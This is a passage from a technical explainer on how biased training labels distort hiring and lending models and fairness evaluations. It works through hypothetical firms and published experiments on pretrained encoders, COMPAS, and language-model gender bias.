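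When the affected group was random, the network recognised 91% of dense images in all three groups with a cut-off chosen on correct labels, almost exactly as before, and about 83% in all three with a cut-off chosen on biased labels. The formula predicts both results, because errors in a group that the model cannot recognise lower all scores without reordering them. These networks learned from the biased labels throughout, so the experiments test the role of group information, not the effect of freezing an encoder.

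### Why random errors are different

The findings on random errors don't carry over to label bias, because biased errors all affect the same kind of applicant. Suppose Brook has 1,000 applicants and an encoder that sorts them perfectly into four clusters of 250, with separate clusters for the qualified and unqualified applicants in each group. If 150 labels flip at random, about 85% of the labels in each cluster remain correct, and the head classifies all four clusters correctly. If managers instead flip 150 labels in the cluster of qualified group B applicants, only 40% of that cluster keeps a favourable label, and the head rejects everyone in it.

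Both datasets contain 15% wrong labels, far below the limit of one half. But the second set of errors follows one of the representation's strong directions, so the head fits those errors as easily as correct labels. A more realistic flip rate of one-third would give the cluster a score of 0.67. The head would still accept these applicants but rank them behind group A's qualified applicants, who score 1.

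Zhu and colleagues quantify this difference with a measure called relative signal strength. For a yes-or-no label, let *p* be the chance that the true label is favourable for applicants with given features, and *q* the chance that the recorded label is. The relative signal strength is (*q* − ½)/(*p* − ½), or zero if that is negative. In the example with scores of 0.512 and 0.768, it is 0.04 for applicants typical of group B and 0.89 for those typical of group A. In their worst-case bounds, the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the relative signal strength, so learning the right yes-or-no answer would take about 500 times as many records for applicants typical of group B as for those typical of group A.

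If *v* rose from 0.4 to 0.5, the score of 0.512 would fall to 0.44. Most of these applicants would then have an unfavourable recorded label, although 80% of them can do the job, and the signal strength would be zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method that uses only the recorded labels is reliable in a region like this. If a tenth of applicants are in such a region, the worst-case error rate of any method is at least 5 percentage points above that of the best possible rule, however much data of the same kind is added.

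They also prove that only symmetric errors are certain to leave the best yes-or-no rule unchanged, whatever the true chances are. With two classes, errors are symmetric if, at any given point, favourable and unfavourable labels are equally likely to flip and fewer than half do. Managers break this condition if they wrongly reject qualified people from one group and make no mistakes in the other direction. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) similarly finds bias substantially harder to correct when error rates differ between groups.

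### A general identity

Isley and colleagues derive a corresponding result for numerical ratings, the source of the 0.8-point example in the previous section. It applies equally to encoders trained without labels. They measure a model's bias as a correspondence experiment would, by rewriting applications to look male or female and averaging the difference in score. Their identity, Proposition 2, is

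bias of the model = baseline bias + label gap × change in the apparent probability of being male.

The baseline bias is the bias that the same test would measure in a model trained on correct labels. The label gap is the average amount that assessors add to men's ratings minus the average amount they add to women's. The last term is how much the rewriting changes the probability, estimated from the representation, that the applicant is male. This term is zero if the rewriting leaves the representation unchanged. It was close to its maximum for the general text embedding that Isley and colleagues tested on university applications.

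If a fraction *π* of the people with the same representation are men, the average distortion in the group's ratings is the women's distortion plus *π* times the label gap. Rewriting an application from female to male changes only *π* in this sum, so the average distortion changes by the label gap times the change in *π*.

This requires the distortion to depend only on group. Among women, for example, it must be unrelated to everything else in the application, which would be false if assessors marked down only borderline cases. Flipped yes-or-no labels don't strictly meet the condition either. Only qualified applicants have favourable labels that can be flipped, so the average loss in group B is *v* times the chance of being qualified, which varies with the features. The formula for flipped labels therefore resembles Proposition 2 but isn't a special case of it.

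The baseline term is also evidence that labels are not the only source of discrimination. For a linear head, Isley and colleagues show that the bias is the average shift in each number of the representation, multiplied by that number's weight and added up. Suppose rewriting an application as male raises one number by 0.5, and a head trained on correct labels gives that number a weight of −0.4, because it stands in for relevant experience that more women have and the representation omits. The baseline bias is then −0.2, against men. A label gap of one point, multiplied by a change in probability of 0.8, adds 0.8 in men's favour, so the total is 0.6 in their favour. A baseline of −0.8 would cancel the label bias completely, so a firm that ran this test and found no difference could still have biased labels.

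### What label independence can still do

These formulas assume that the head has learned the average label exactly, which requires plenty of data and a flexible enough head. In practice the head only approximates that average, and the error sometimes helps.

The argument is clearest for a simple head, such as Xue and colleagues' linear head, which has a penalty, β, on large weights. If a direction in the representation has strength *s* (its squared singular value), the head reproduces a fraction *s*/(*s* + β) of any pattern in the labels along that direction. With β at 0.1, it reproduces 91% of a pattern along a direction of strength 1, but 9% along one of strength 0.01. If group membership is a weak direction after pretraining, the head will reproduce little of the managers' bias. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that training the encoder on the biased labels could strengthen that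 direction, which learning the representation without labels prevents.

The protection depends on luck, because general pretraining does not ensure that group membership is only weakly encoded. The penalty also applies equally to useful information, so if the best evidence of ability is weakly encoded too, the head will use little of it.

With only 20 past applicants of each kind, Brook's estimate of the gap between 0.512 and 0.768 would be imprecise, but it would be too large as often as too small. Having few labels would therefore not reduce the average penalty on group B unless training also penalized large weights in the head. However, a pretrained encoder needs fewer labels, as Yfantidou and colleagues note from earlier work. Brook could then train the head on a few hundred applications that several assessors had judged carefully, instead of on thousands of old decisions.

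Compression can help as well. An encoder that describes each applicant in 16 numbers, as *CARTA* does for card payments, must leave out some information, possibly including the applicant's group. What it leaves out depends on the pretraining task. In the example with 400 weak proxies, an encoder limited to one number would use it for its best guess at the group, because nothing else helps to fill in the hidden features. Before relying on compression, a firm would have to test how well the compressed representation predicts the group.

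## How to judge a remedy when the only labels are the biased ones

A firm that knows some applicants' groups can test how well a representation reveals an applicant's group. Testing whether a remedy has improved the firm's decisions is harder. Most tests compare a model's decisions with labels that the firm kept out of training, but those labels come from the same managers or loan officers as the training labels. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, describe accuracy measured this way as "label alignment". When a label is wrong, the test counts a model's correct decision as a mistake.

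### One shortlist, two sets of labels

In the earlier shortlisting example, Brook's managers hired all 50 able applicants from group A but only 25 of the 50 able applicants from group B. The model shortlisted 40 of those hired from group A and 20 of those hired from group B.

Suppose a remedy leaves group A's shortlist unchanged and expands group B's to 40 people, all able to do the job. The managers had hired 20 of these people and wrongly rejected the other 20. The table counts group B's 100 applicants against each label.

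| Group B, after the remedy | Hired (recorded) | Rejected (recorded) | Able (intended) | Not able (intended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Not shortlisted | 5 | 55 | 10 | 50 |

Everyone on the new shortlist can do the job, but half of the group B selections look like mistakes when Brook checks them against the managers' decisions. The usual measures give the following results.

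| | Before, recorded labels | After, recorded labels | Before, intended labels | After, intended labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, both groups together | 92.5% | 82.5% | 80% | 90% |
| Qualified people shortlisted, group A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Qualified people shortlisted, group B | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Unqualified people shortlisted, group A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unqualified people shortlisted, group B | 0% | 27% | 0% | 0% |

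Measured against the recorded labels, the remedy reduces accuracy by 10 points, does not improve equal opportunity and seems to lower the standard for group B. But it raises accuracy by 10 points and closes a 40-point gap when measured against the intended labels. An analyst with only the recorded labels would probably report a trade-off between fairness and accuracy and might drop the remedy.

The measured gap between groups can even shrink while the real gap grows, which *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls the "biased ruler effect". When the researchers raised label corruption from 50% to 75% in a test on photographs of faces, the gap measured with the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, but the gap measured with clean labels rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

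Demographic parity needs no labels, but it can mislead if files are missing. Favier and colleagues prove that a model can recover the true chances exactly and still fail demographic parity on the surviving records. Suppose half of group B's applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 10% chance, so the average is 50%, the same as in group A. If Alder loses the files of half the group B applicants who repaid, the remaining files come mostly from the weaker applicants. A perfect model would give them an average score of 39%, so Alder might wrongly conclude that the model is unfair to group B.

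### How far off the measured figures could be

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculate how far true error rates can differ from measured ones. They study tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, where the recorded label is a new arrest. Their method also applies to hiring.

Let *s* be the share of a group that the managers hired and the model shortlists, and *n* the share that the managers hired and the model passes over. Let *α* be the share that the managers wrongly rejected, and *α*₀ the part of *α* that the model also passes over. The model then misses this fraction of the group's qualified people:

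(*n* + *α*₀) / (*n* + *s* + *α*).

In Brook's group B, *α* is 0.25. The original model shortlisted nobody the managers had rejected, so *α*₀ is also 0.25, and the model missed 60% of the qualified people (0.30/0.50). The remedied model shortlisted 20 rejected applicants. If Brook knew how many rejections were wrong but not which ones, it could say only that *α*₀ is between 0.05 and 0.25 for this model, and that the model misses between 20% and 60% of the qualified people. That range is wide, but its upper end is the original model's miss rate, so the remedied model is no worse on this measure.

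Fogliato and colleagues applied this reasoning to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Measured against recorded arrests, its ranking accuracy for white defendants was 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, enough to equalise the two races' reoffending rates, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

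Defenders of COMPAS pointed out that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. Just 20 uncaught white reoffenders, all with the same score, would be enough for a standard statistical test to reject the claim that the two groups reoffended at equal rates. In data from Pennsylvania, a different tool seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk, but the discrepancy could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

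These are extreme cases, in which the reoffenders who were not caught have whatever scores would change the result most. The data alone cannot rule them out, but evidence about who gets caught could narrow the range of possible results.

### Simulated data

Researchers who simulate their data know the unbiased label for every example. Wick, Panda and Tristan used simulated data in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) to challenge the idea that fairness must reduce accuracy. They criticized researchers for acknowledging label bias when designing fair models but ignoring it when evaluating them.

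In one experiment, researchers generated simulated people whose true labels did not depend on group, then flipped some labels to create biased ones. Models that enforced similar selection rates across groups sometimes scored worse than an ordinary model on the biased labels, but they scored better on the true ones. Their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

The result depends on the simulation's assumption that the groups were equally qualified. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their argument can appear to beg the question. They reply that the result was not guaranteed, since a model that selects people at random is also fair by this measure. They also tested records from COMPAS, treating the recorded outcomes as true and adding bias to them. When they left the real difference between groups in place, enforcing equal rates reduced accuracy even on the unbiased labels until they had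 added enough bias, and then improved it.

One method in *Unlocking Fairness* (NeurIPS 2019) penalised the model if its average scores on unlabelled data differed between groups. It kept selection rates nearly equal even when the labelled sample was unrepresentative. A referee objected, on the paper's NeurIPS review page, that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair. That would be a strong assumption for CVs, which record earlier employers' decisions.

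### Real data with added bias

Another approach is to corrupt only the training labels of a real dataset, which keeps the complicated relationships among real features. Ceccon and colleagues did this, as did Isley and colleagues in their study of university admissions.

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested standard fairness methods this way on four real datasets, including German credit records, and one synthetic dataset. They tried flip rates from 0% to 90% and 100 combinations of missing records. Many of the methods became much less fair and less accurate as the bias increased. An ordinary model trained on the original labels was often both fairer and more accurate than a fairness method trained on corrupted labels.

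Sharma and colleagues caution that their procedure, which flips labels at random within a group, cannot recreate real bias. Because the flips are random, a remedy that works in their test could fail at a firm whose managers discriminate mainly in borderline cases. If the original labels are already biased, a remedy can also score well in the test by restoring that bias.

### Later outcomes

A firm can sometimes train a model on people's judgements and test it on what happened afterwards. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used records of 856 pupils that contain both their school results and people's predictions of those results. They assumed the predictions were much more biased, trained models on them, and tested the models against both the predictions and the actual results.

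Greater fairness came with lower accuracy when accuracy was measured against the biased predictions, but with higher accuracy when it was measured against the actual school results. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased predictions did worse on the actual results, so the usual test would have led to a bad choice of method. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real people made the biased predictions. But the dataset is small, and the school results may also contain some bias.

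In lending, the later outcome is repayment, which a bank sees only for approved applicants. One correction weights each borrower by the inverse of their chance of approval, so a borrower who had a 5% chance counts as 20 people. Rateike and colleagues warn that such weights can make the results unstable, because a few borrowers who were unlikely to be approved dominate the estimate. The correction also can't account for a kind of applicant the bank never approved, because the repayment data include no such borrowers.

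A later outcome can also depend on other people's biased decisions. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. A manager's later performance rating could have the same problem.

### Labels from a field experiment

Sariola and colleagues tested a common remedy for biased training data in *The Illusion of Fairness*, using a correspondence experiment in which the groups are equally qualified on paper.

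Sariola and colleagues used data from an age discrimination experiment in which Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The jobs were in retail sales, administration, security and janitorial work, and the applicants were aged 29–31, 49–51 or 64–66. Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups and trained models to predict callbacks from about 39,000 of the résumés. The features included age group, city, education and skills such as Spanish. Employers had called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the older ones.

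As a remedy, the researchers resampled the training data, randomly deleting older applicants without callbacks until both age groups had the same callback rate. Doing this on the full dataset would remove about 6,300 applicants.

Each model then shortlisted the 16% of test applicants with the highest scores, matching the employers' overall callback rate. The researchers measured fairness by the gap in false positive rates: the share of young applicants with unfavourable labels who were shortlisted, minus the same share for older applicants. A positive gap means the model favours young applicants.

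A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a gap of 3.8 percentage points without a remedy. Resampling appeared to reverse the gap to −3.1, a slight preference for older applicants. But when the researchers repaired the test labels to remove the estimated effect of age discrimination, the same resampled model had a gap of 4.2 points in favour of the young. After resampling, a neural network had a gap of 9.5 points on the repaired labels.

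To repair the labels, the researchers used a random forest to predict each applicant's chance of a callback as a young person and as an older one. The difference between the two predictions estimates how much age affected that chance. They then removed a callback from one young applicant and gave one to an older applicant, and repeated this until the two groups' callback rates were equal. On the full dataset, this takes about 408 changes in each direction, or 2% of all labels.

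Their own remedy repaired the training labels in the same way. They also repeated the tests after doubling the employers' discrimination by removing older applicants who had received callbacks. The table gives the random forest's results.

| Training data | Test labels | Gap | Gap with discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | Recorded | −3.1 points | −3.8 points |
| Resampled | Repaired | 4.2 points | 13.3 points |
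| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points | 4.9 points |

Repairing the training labels reduced the gap by 60% compared with resampling, at a cost of about one point in ranking accuracy.

Finally, the researchers altered the sample so that 90% of young applicants and 10% of older ones listed Spanish, which employers valued. The resampled neural network then had a gap of −11 points on the recorded labels and 27 points on the repaired ones. In real applicant pools, groups often differ in skills that employers value, so a firm's own data could be more misleading than the experiment's.

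The results are good evidence that a test on biased labels can get even the direction of discrimination wrong. The evidence for the researchers' remedy is weaker. They repaired the training and test labels with the same procedure, which gave a model trained on repaired labels an advantage in the test. They also did not score the untreated model on repaired labels, so the comparison does not show whether resampling helped.

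The repair relies on guesses about which individual decisions were wrong. It is meant to correct decisions in which age was decisive, but the algorithm as printed gives callbacks to the rejected older applicants whose age seems to have mattered least. This may be a misprint. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with a ranking accuracy below 0.6.

### Is the trade-off circular?

Cooper and Abrams object to the idea of trading fairness against accuracy when the labels are biased. They argue that if accuracy means agreement with unfair decisions, the trade-off is between fairness and unfairness, "which is tautological". Equal opportunity has the same problem because it also relies on the biased labels, as Brook's shortlist showed.

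A lender or employer may have only biased labels to measure against. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that collecting true outcomes is often difficult, expensive or unethical. A bank, for example, would have to lend to people it expects to default. Defrance and colleagues suggest that a firm in this position should decide how much unfairness it will tolerate, then choose the most accurate method within that limit. Their own results on the pupils' records show that this advice is risky.

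The trade-off can also be real when groups differ in the intended label, which was one of Hardt and colleagues' objections to demographic parity. Favier and colleagues add that the trade-off makes sense if fairness is a legal constraint that a firm must meet regardless of the truth about the groups. It is misleading when the remedy is meant to recover the truth from biased records.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to treating a loss of measured accuracy as a loss of real accuracy. A firm can still use its labels if it asks how biased they would have to be to change its choice. *The Fragility of Fairness* extends this kind of analysis to several sources of bias.

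Comparing Brook's two models may not require many new labels. They disagree about only 20 people, so the remedied model is more accurate if more than ten of them can do the job. Brook could offer those 20 a paid work trial, which would be much cheaper than reassessing all 200 applicants. The assessors would have to be people who did not share the managers' bias, and the trial would need a larger sample if the result was close.

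### Questions for reading an experiment

- Who or what produced the test labels, and could the same bias have affected them?
- Did the researchers assume that the groups were equally qualified, and did the remedy still work without that assumption?
- If they added the bias themselves, does it resemble what a prejudiced manager or loan officer would do?
- If the labels are later outcomes, what happened to the people who never got the job or the loan?
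- Did the same procedure correct both the training labels and the test labels?
- If the remedy is a new encoder, did the researchers keep the prediction head and its training labels the same?
- How many wrong test labels would it take to reverse the result?

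## Experiments with encoders trained without labels

The most direct test of label-free pretraining would use hiring or lending decisions with a known bias. Researchers would train one encoder on the decisions and another without them, attach the same kind of head to both, and compare the results with correct labels. Yfantidou and colleagues and the other researchers discussed below each ran only part of this test. They used medical records, online biographies, photographs and income data, and none of them had hiring or lending labels with a known bias.

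### Medical and behavioural records

Yfantidou and colleagues used three datasets of measurements taken over time. MIMIC contains readings from about 18,000 intensive-care patients, and the task is to predict from the first 48 hours who will die in hospital. MESA contains movement and light readings from about 1,800 people, and the task is to detect whether they are asleep. GLOBEM covers the phone use, location and sleep of several hundred people, some of whom reported depression.

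The researchers pretrained a three-layer encoder contrastively, making two versions of each recording by rescaling it and inverting the signal. In some runs they froze all three layers and trained only the head. In others they fine-tuned one, two or all three layers. The comparison model had a similar design but was trained on the labels from the start.

To measure fairness, they compared a disadvantaged group with an advantaged one on five rates: the positive prediction rate and four error rates. For each, they divided one group's rate by the other's and recorded how far the result was from 1. If a model gives positive predictions to 30% of one group and 40% of the other, the ratio is 0.75 and the deviation from parity is 0.25. They treated deviations below 0.2 as acceptable.

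The table compares the label-trained model with the best pretrained one.

| Dataset | Average deviation from parity | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.24 with labels, 0.21 pretrained | 0.839 with labels, 0.829 pretrained |
| GLOBEM | 0.23 with labels, 0.17 pretrained | 0.534 with labels, 0.524 pretrained |
| MESA | No significant difference | 0.830 with labels, 0.811 pretrained |

The largest improvement was on GLOBEM, where neither model could do the task. The 95% interval for the label-trained model's accuracy ran from 0.49 to 0.57, which includes 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing. Pretraining also made the ranking much worse for disabled people in that dataset, lowering the score from 0.61 to 0.32, although there were few of them and the intervals are wide.

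On MIMIC, some gaps narrowed because the model became less accurate for the patients for whom it had been most accurate. The gap in ranking accuracy between patients who paid for themselves and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, fell from 0.20 to 0.16. Accuracy for Medicaid patients stayed at 0.79, while accuracy for self-paying patients fell from 0.98 to 0.94. Accuracy also did not improve for Black patients, for whom both models did worse than average (0.762 with labels, 0.759 pretrained).

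The labels are a bigger problem for the argument because they came from deaths in hospital, sleep recordings and people's own reports of depression, none of which is a discriminatory decision. If the labels contained little discrimination, an encoder could not become fairer by avoiding them, so the improvement on MIMIC probably has another cause. Pretraining may help when a group has few labelled records. When the researchers limited the labels on MIMIC to 20 or fewer patients per ethnic group, the two models were about equally unfair. From 40 patients upwards, the pretrained model became fair faster.

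Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Self-supervised and Supervised Models for Sequential Data*, had already reported a similar gain on MIMIC with a different measure, the ratio of overall error rates. The ratio's deviation from parity fell from 0.125 to 0.095. This is not independent confirmation, because the patients and the method were the same.

### Less influence from the labels was not fairer

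Yfantidou and colleagues' best model kept only the encoder's middle layer frozen and fine-tuned the first and last layers on the labels. On MIMIC and GLOBEM, unfairness was lowest with a moderate amount of fine-tuning and higher at both extremes. These results differ from what we would expect if discrimination enters an encoder through the labels, since the fairest model should then be the one whose encoder never learns from them.

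The paper's appendix lists all five ratios for each group. Averaging their deviations gives the following figures, which differ slightly from the headline ones.

| Dataset | Trained on labels from the start | Pretrained, two of three layers fine-tuned | Pretrained, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| GLOBEM | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| MESA | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On this calculation, the frozen encoder loses nearly all of its fairness advantage on MIMIC over the model trained on labels throughout. The averages combine very different results for different attributes. On MIMIC, the frozen encoder came closest to parity for age, ethnicity and insurance, but it gave one sex positive predictions 1.9 times as often as the other, compared with 1.3 times for the label-trained model.

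The researchers suggest that a moderate amount of fine-tuning balances general knowledge of the data with information from the labels. This explanation fits their results, but it differs from the argument about discriminatory labels. It also gives a lender little guidance, because the lender has to find the best amount by testing, and the test labels may be biased too.

The pretrained encoder also seems to have separated the groups more. The researchers picked the most typical patient in each group and measured the distances between these patients' representations, which averaged 7.3 in the pretrained model and 4.3 in the label-trained one. Distances in two networks are hard to compare, since one network's representations may simply have larger values. But Medicaid patients were also closer to one another than to self-paying patients in the pretrained model, and not in the label-trained one.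 This agrees with the theory that contrastive pretraining does nothing in particular to remove information about group membership.

The researchers considered the standard datasets on income, reoffending and German credit too small for pretraining, so they left them out. A lender with millions of accounts could pretrain its own encoder, but an employer with a few hundred files would have to use someone else's.

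### Language models after fine-tuning

An employer that uses software to read CVs would probably start from a pretrained language model. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested how much of such a model's own bias survives fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words in general text, and fine-tuned it on two tasks.

The first task was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The data contained over 400,000 biographies. The researchers inferred gender from the original pronouns and measured bias by comparing how often the model classified women's and men's biographies correctly. The second task was to detect toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers measured how often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that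 mentioned a group, such as gay people.

Before fine-tuning, they altered the pretrained model in three ways. They replaced its weights with random ones, added random noise to its word representations, or subtracted the directions in which those representations encode bias. The subtraction turns a word's representation *h* into

*h* − *γ* × (the part of *h* that lies along the bias directions),

where *γ* = 1 removes that part exactly and larger values overcorrect.

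On the biographies, the subtraction reduced the model's association between pronouns and jobs, as measured before fine-tuning, but barely affected the finished classifier. Surgeons whose biographies had used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as those whose biographies had used "she". Even with *γ* at 50, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the pattern in the unaltered model.

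The comparison with random weights is the most relevant to label-free pretraining, because a model that starts from random weights learns everything from the task's labels, while RoBERTa starts with a representation learned without them. After fine-tuning, the two models' disparities across occupations were similar, with a correlation of 0.93. Pretraining raised accuracy from 80% to 86% but did not make the classifier fairer. On toxic comments, the model without pretraining had slightly less bias for the typical group, though not for the groups it treated worst.

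A regression then compared two possible sources of the remaining bias: the task data and the pretrained model. A 10% rise in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" went with a 6.5% rise in women's relative chance of correct classification. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as the subtraction did for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%. In the comments, a 10% rise in toxic mentions of a group went with 6.3% more false alarms, while a large increase in the pretrained model's negative associations went with 3.7% more.

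Steed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data explain most of the bias. But their term "dataset bias" does not mean label bias. A biography is labelled "surgeon" because the person is a surgeon, and few of the biographies with that label use "she". The toxicity labels are closer to a manager's decisions because they depend on annotators' judgement, and the researchers accept that annotators' prejudices could have distorted their measurements.

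Editing the fine-tuning data reduced bias less than the regression suggests it would. Balancing the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation left the pattern of bias almost unchanged. Deleting every comment that mentioned a given group helped only if the model had no pretraining. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had already learned from the web that words such as "gay" often appear in insults, and so flagged comments containing them without having seen any labelled examples. An encoder's own associations may therefore matter most for groups that the labelled data doesn't mention.

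Baksi and colleagues repeated much of this with a similar model, BERT, and also found that balancing the pronouns did not help. They then searched BERT's representations for the words closest to "he" and "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the pretrained model's bias in every occupation. The same step might help with proxy words in CVs, such as "women's".

The effects of an encoder's earlier training can sometimes persist after fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes training a language model on one task with a penalty for bias, replacing its head, and fine-tuning it on another task without the penalty. According to Steed and colleagues, this can reduce bias in the second task. However, the encoder learned from labels and an explicit bias penalty, so the result is not evidence that training without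 labels reduces bias.

### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Many firms now use language models without fine-tuning them. They write instructions, called a prompt, and leave the model's weights unchanged. The associations the model already learned then have more influence on the result, because no new training overwrites them.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on 3,160 sentences. Each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model must decide which person the pronoun refers to. The grammar settles the answer in only half of the sentences. For each occupation, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

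In every model, this figure correlated at 0.94 or higher across 40 occupations with the same measurement taken from the model's word probabilities before prompting. Earlier studies usually measured bias one way before adaptation and another way afterwards, which may be why some found little connection.

A high correlation means the same occupations remained biased in the same direction, but the amount of bias could change. In the largest Llama model, average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers used a prompt, even though the pattern remained. The researchers do not claim that the bias before prompting caused the bias afterwards.

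Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the bias. A smaller Llama model's average bias fell from 28% to 15% with 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, concentrated on the most biased occupations. One debiasing prompt reduced that model's bias to 6% but left the correlation at 0.88 or higher in the other three models. In an earlier paper, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models*, the correlation stayed above 0.9 even when the prompt instructed models to be fair.

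If Brook asked a language model to rate CVs without showing it any past decisions, the managers' label bias could not affect the ratings, but the ratings could still reflect associations between sex and occupation that the model had learned from general text. A frozen encoder with a trained head is between prompting and fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder and Sivakumar and colleagues trained no head, so neither experiment tested this setup.

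### Social associations in image encoders

Researchers can use image encoders trained without labels to study associations that did not come from task labels. Sirotkin and colleagues used a test by Steed and Caliskan (2021), who had already found human-like associations in image models trained this way. The test adapts a psychological experiment on how readily people connect two ideas.

Suppose the test is whether an encoder associates men with careers and women with family. For each photograph of a person, it compares the representation's average similarity to pictures of careers with its average similarity to pictures of family:

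*s* = average similarity to career pictures − average similarity to family pictures.

If *s* is higher for men than for women, the researchers shuffle the photographs between the two groups up to 10,000 times. They count an association as a bias if shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the original one.

Sirotkin and colleagues ran 39 such tests on 11 encoders trained without labels. All had the same architecture and learned from the same ImageNet images, but their pretraining tasks differed. At a 1% significance level, the final layer of an encoder trained to detect how an image had been rotated showed no biases. An encoder trained by grouping similar images showed two, and the contrastive encoders showed between 8 and 12. Some contrastive encoders had more biases than a network trained on ImageNet's labels.

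The researchers suggest that contrastive training strengthens chance resemblances between pictures because it pulls similar images together. If so, a firm cannot treat all label-free encoders as equivalent, since the choice of pretraining task matters. The statistical evidence for the difference is weak (p = 0.049).

The test itself also has a weakness, because it may partly detect the brightness of the pictures. Pictures of pleasant things and photographs of people with light skin both tended to be brighter. A network with random weights, which cannot have learned any stereotype, showed many biases too, and 11 of 13 remained when the researchers scrambled the pixels in some of the pictures. This weakness mostly affects an encoder's early layers, but the contrast between pretraining tasks appeared in the deepest ones.

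To see whether the associations affected decisions, the researchers trained classifiers on two of the encoders to recognise relationships between people in photographs. The classifier recognised 83% of all-male professional groups with the contrastive encoder and 75% with the encoder trained by grouping. For all-female professional groups, the figures were 82% and 73%. These match 9 and 8 out of 11, so the difference may be a single photograph.

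### Data in tables

Lenders mostly hold their data in tables. The closest comparison to their situation is a side result in Chai and Wang's *Self-Supervised Fair Representation Learning without Demographics* on two datasets, COMPAS and Adult. The task in Adult is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

The paper compares its own method with two baseline encoders, one trained contrastively with the labels and the other contrastively without them. The encoder trained without labels was given a linear head, which was trained on a labelled sample a quarter the size of the unlabelled training data. The table gives the gaps between groups in predicted outcomes and in error rates, in percentage points.

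| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Prediction gap, with labels | Prediction gap, without labels | Error gap, with labels | Error gap, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 19.2 | 19.2 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| COMPAS, race | 22.3 | 22.2 | 38.4 | 38.3 |
| Adult, sex | 19.3 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| Adult, race | 13.8 | 13.8 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

Training the encoder without labels changed each gap by at most about half a point, well within the variation between runs, and lowered accuracy by just over one point. This is what the formulas for a trained head predict if both encoders reveal the group equally well. Part of each gap may reflect real differences in income or reoffending, which no encoder should be expected to remove. But the COMPAS labels are based on arrests, which may be biased, and training the encoder without those labels did not help there either.

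Chai and Wang's own method did reduce the gaps. At each step, it finds the labelled examples that the model predicts worst. It then gives more weight to unlabelled examples if training the encoder on them would also improve those predictions, and ignores examples that would make them worse. On COMPAS, this cut the error gap between races from 38 to 24 points.

The method never uses the sensitive attribute, so it appeals to firms that may not collect it. But it does use labels, both to first train the encoder and to set the weights. If a bank's labelled sample came from biased loan officers, the examples with the worst predictions would include creditworthy applicants whom the officers had wrongly refused. The method would then put the most weight on reproducing those refusals.

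*FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses both the labels and the group to train its encoder. It pairs each member of the advantaged group who has a favourable label with a member of the disadvantaged group who also has one, and training pulls their representations together. Everyone else is paired with someone who has the same label and belongs to the same group. Even the version the paper calls "unsupervised" chooses its pairs this way, and it also trains on the labels directly.

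The researchers compared FairContrast with SCARF and VIME, two methods that pretrain on features alone. SCARF is contrastive, and VIME learns to detect and restore altered features. The table gives the largest gap in favourable predictions over five runs, in percentage points. The sensitive attribute is sex in Adult and age in the other two datasets.

| Method | Encoder first learns from | Adult | German credit | Patients' health risk |
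|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Labels | 18.6 | 31.3 | 64.7 |
| *SCARF* | Features only | 18.5 | 18.6 | 64.4 |
| VIME | Features only | 17.8 | 4.8 | 61.9 |
| FairContrast, "unsupervised" | Features, labels and group | 12.0 | 3.0 | 44.1 |
| FairContrast, supervised | Features, labels and group | 2.6 | 1.0 | 41.4 |

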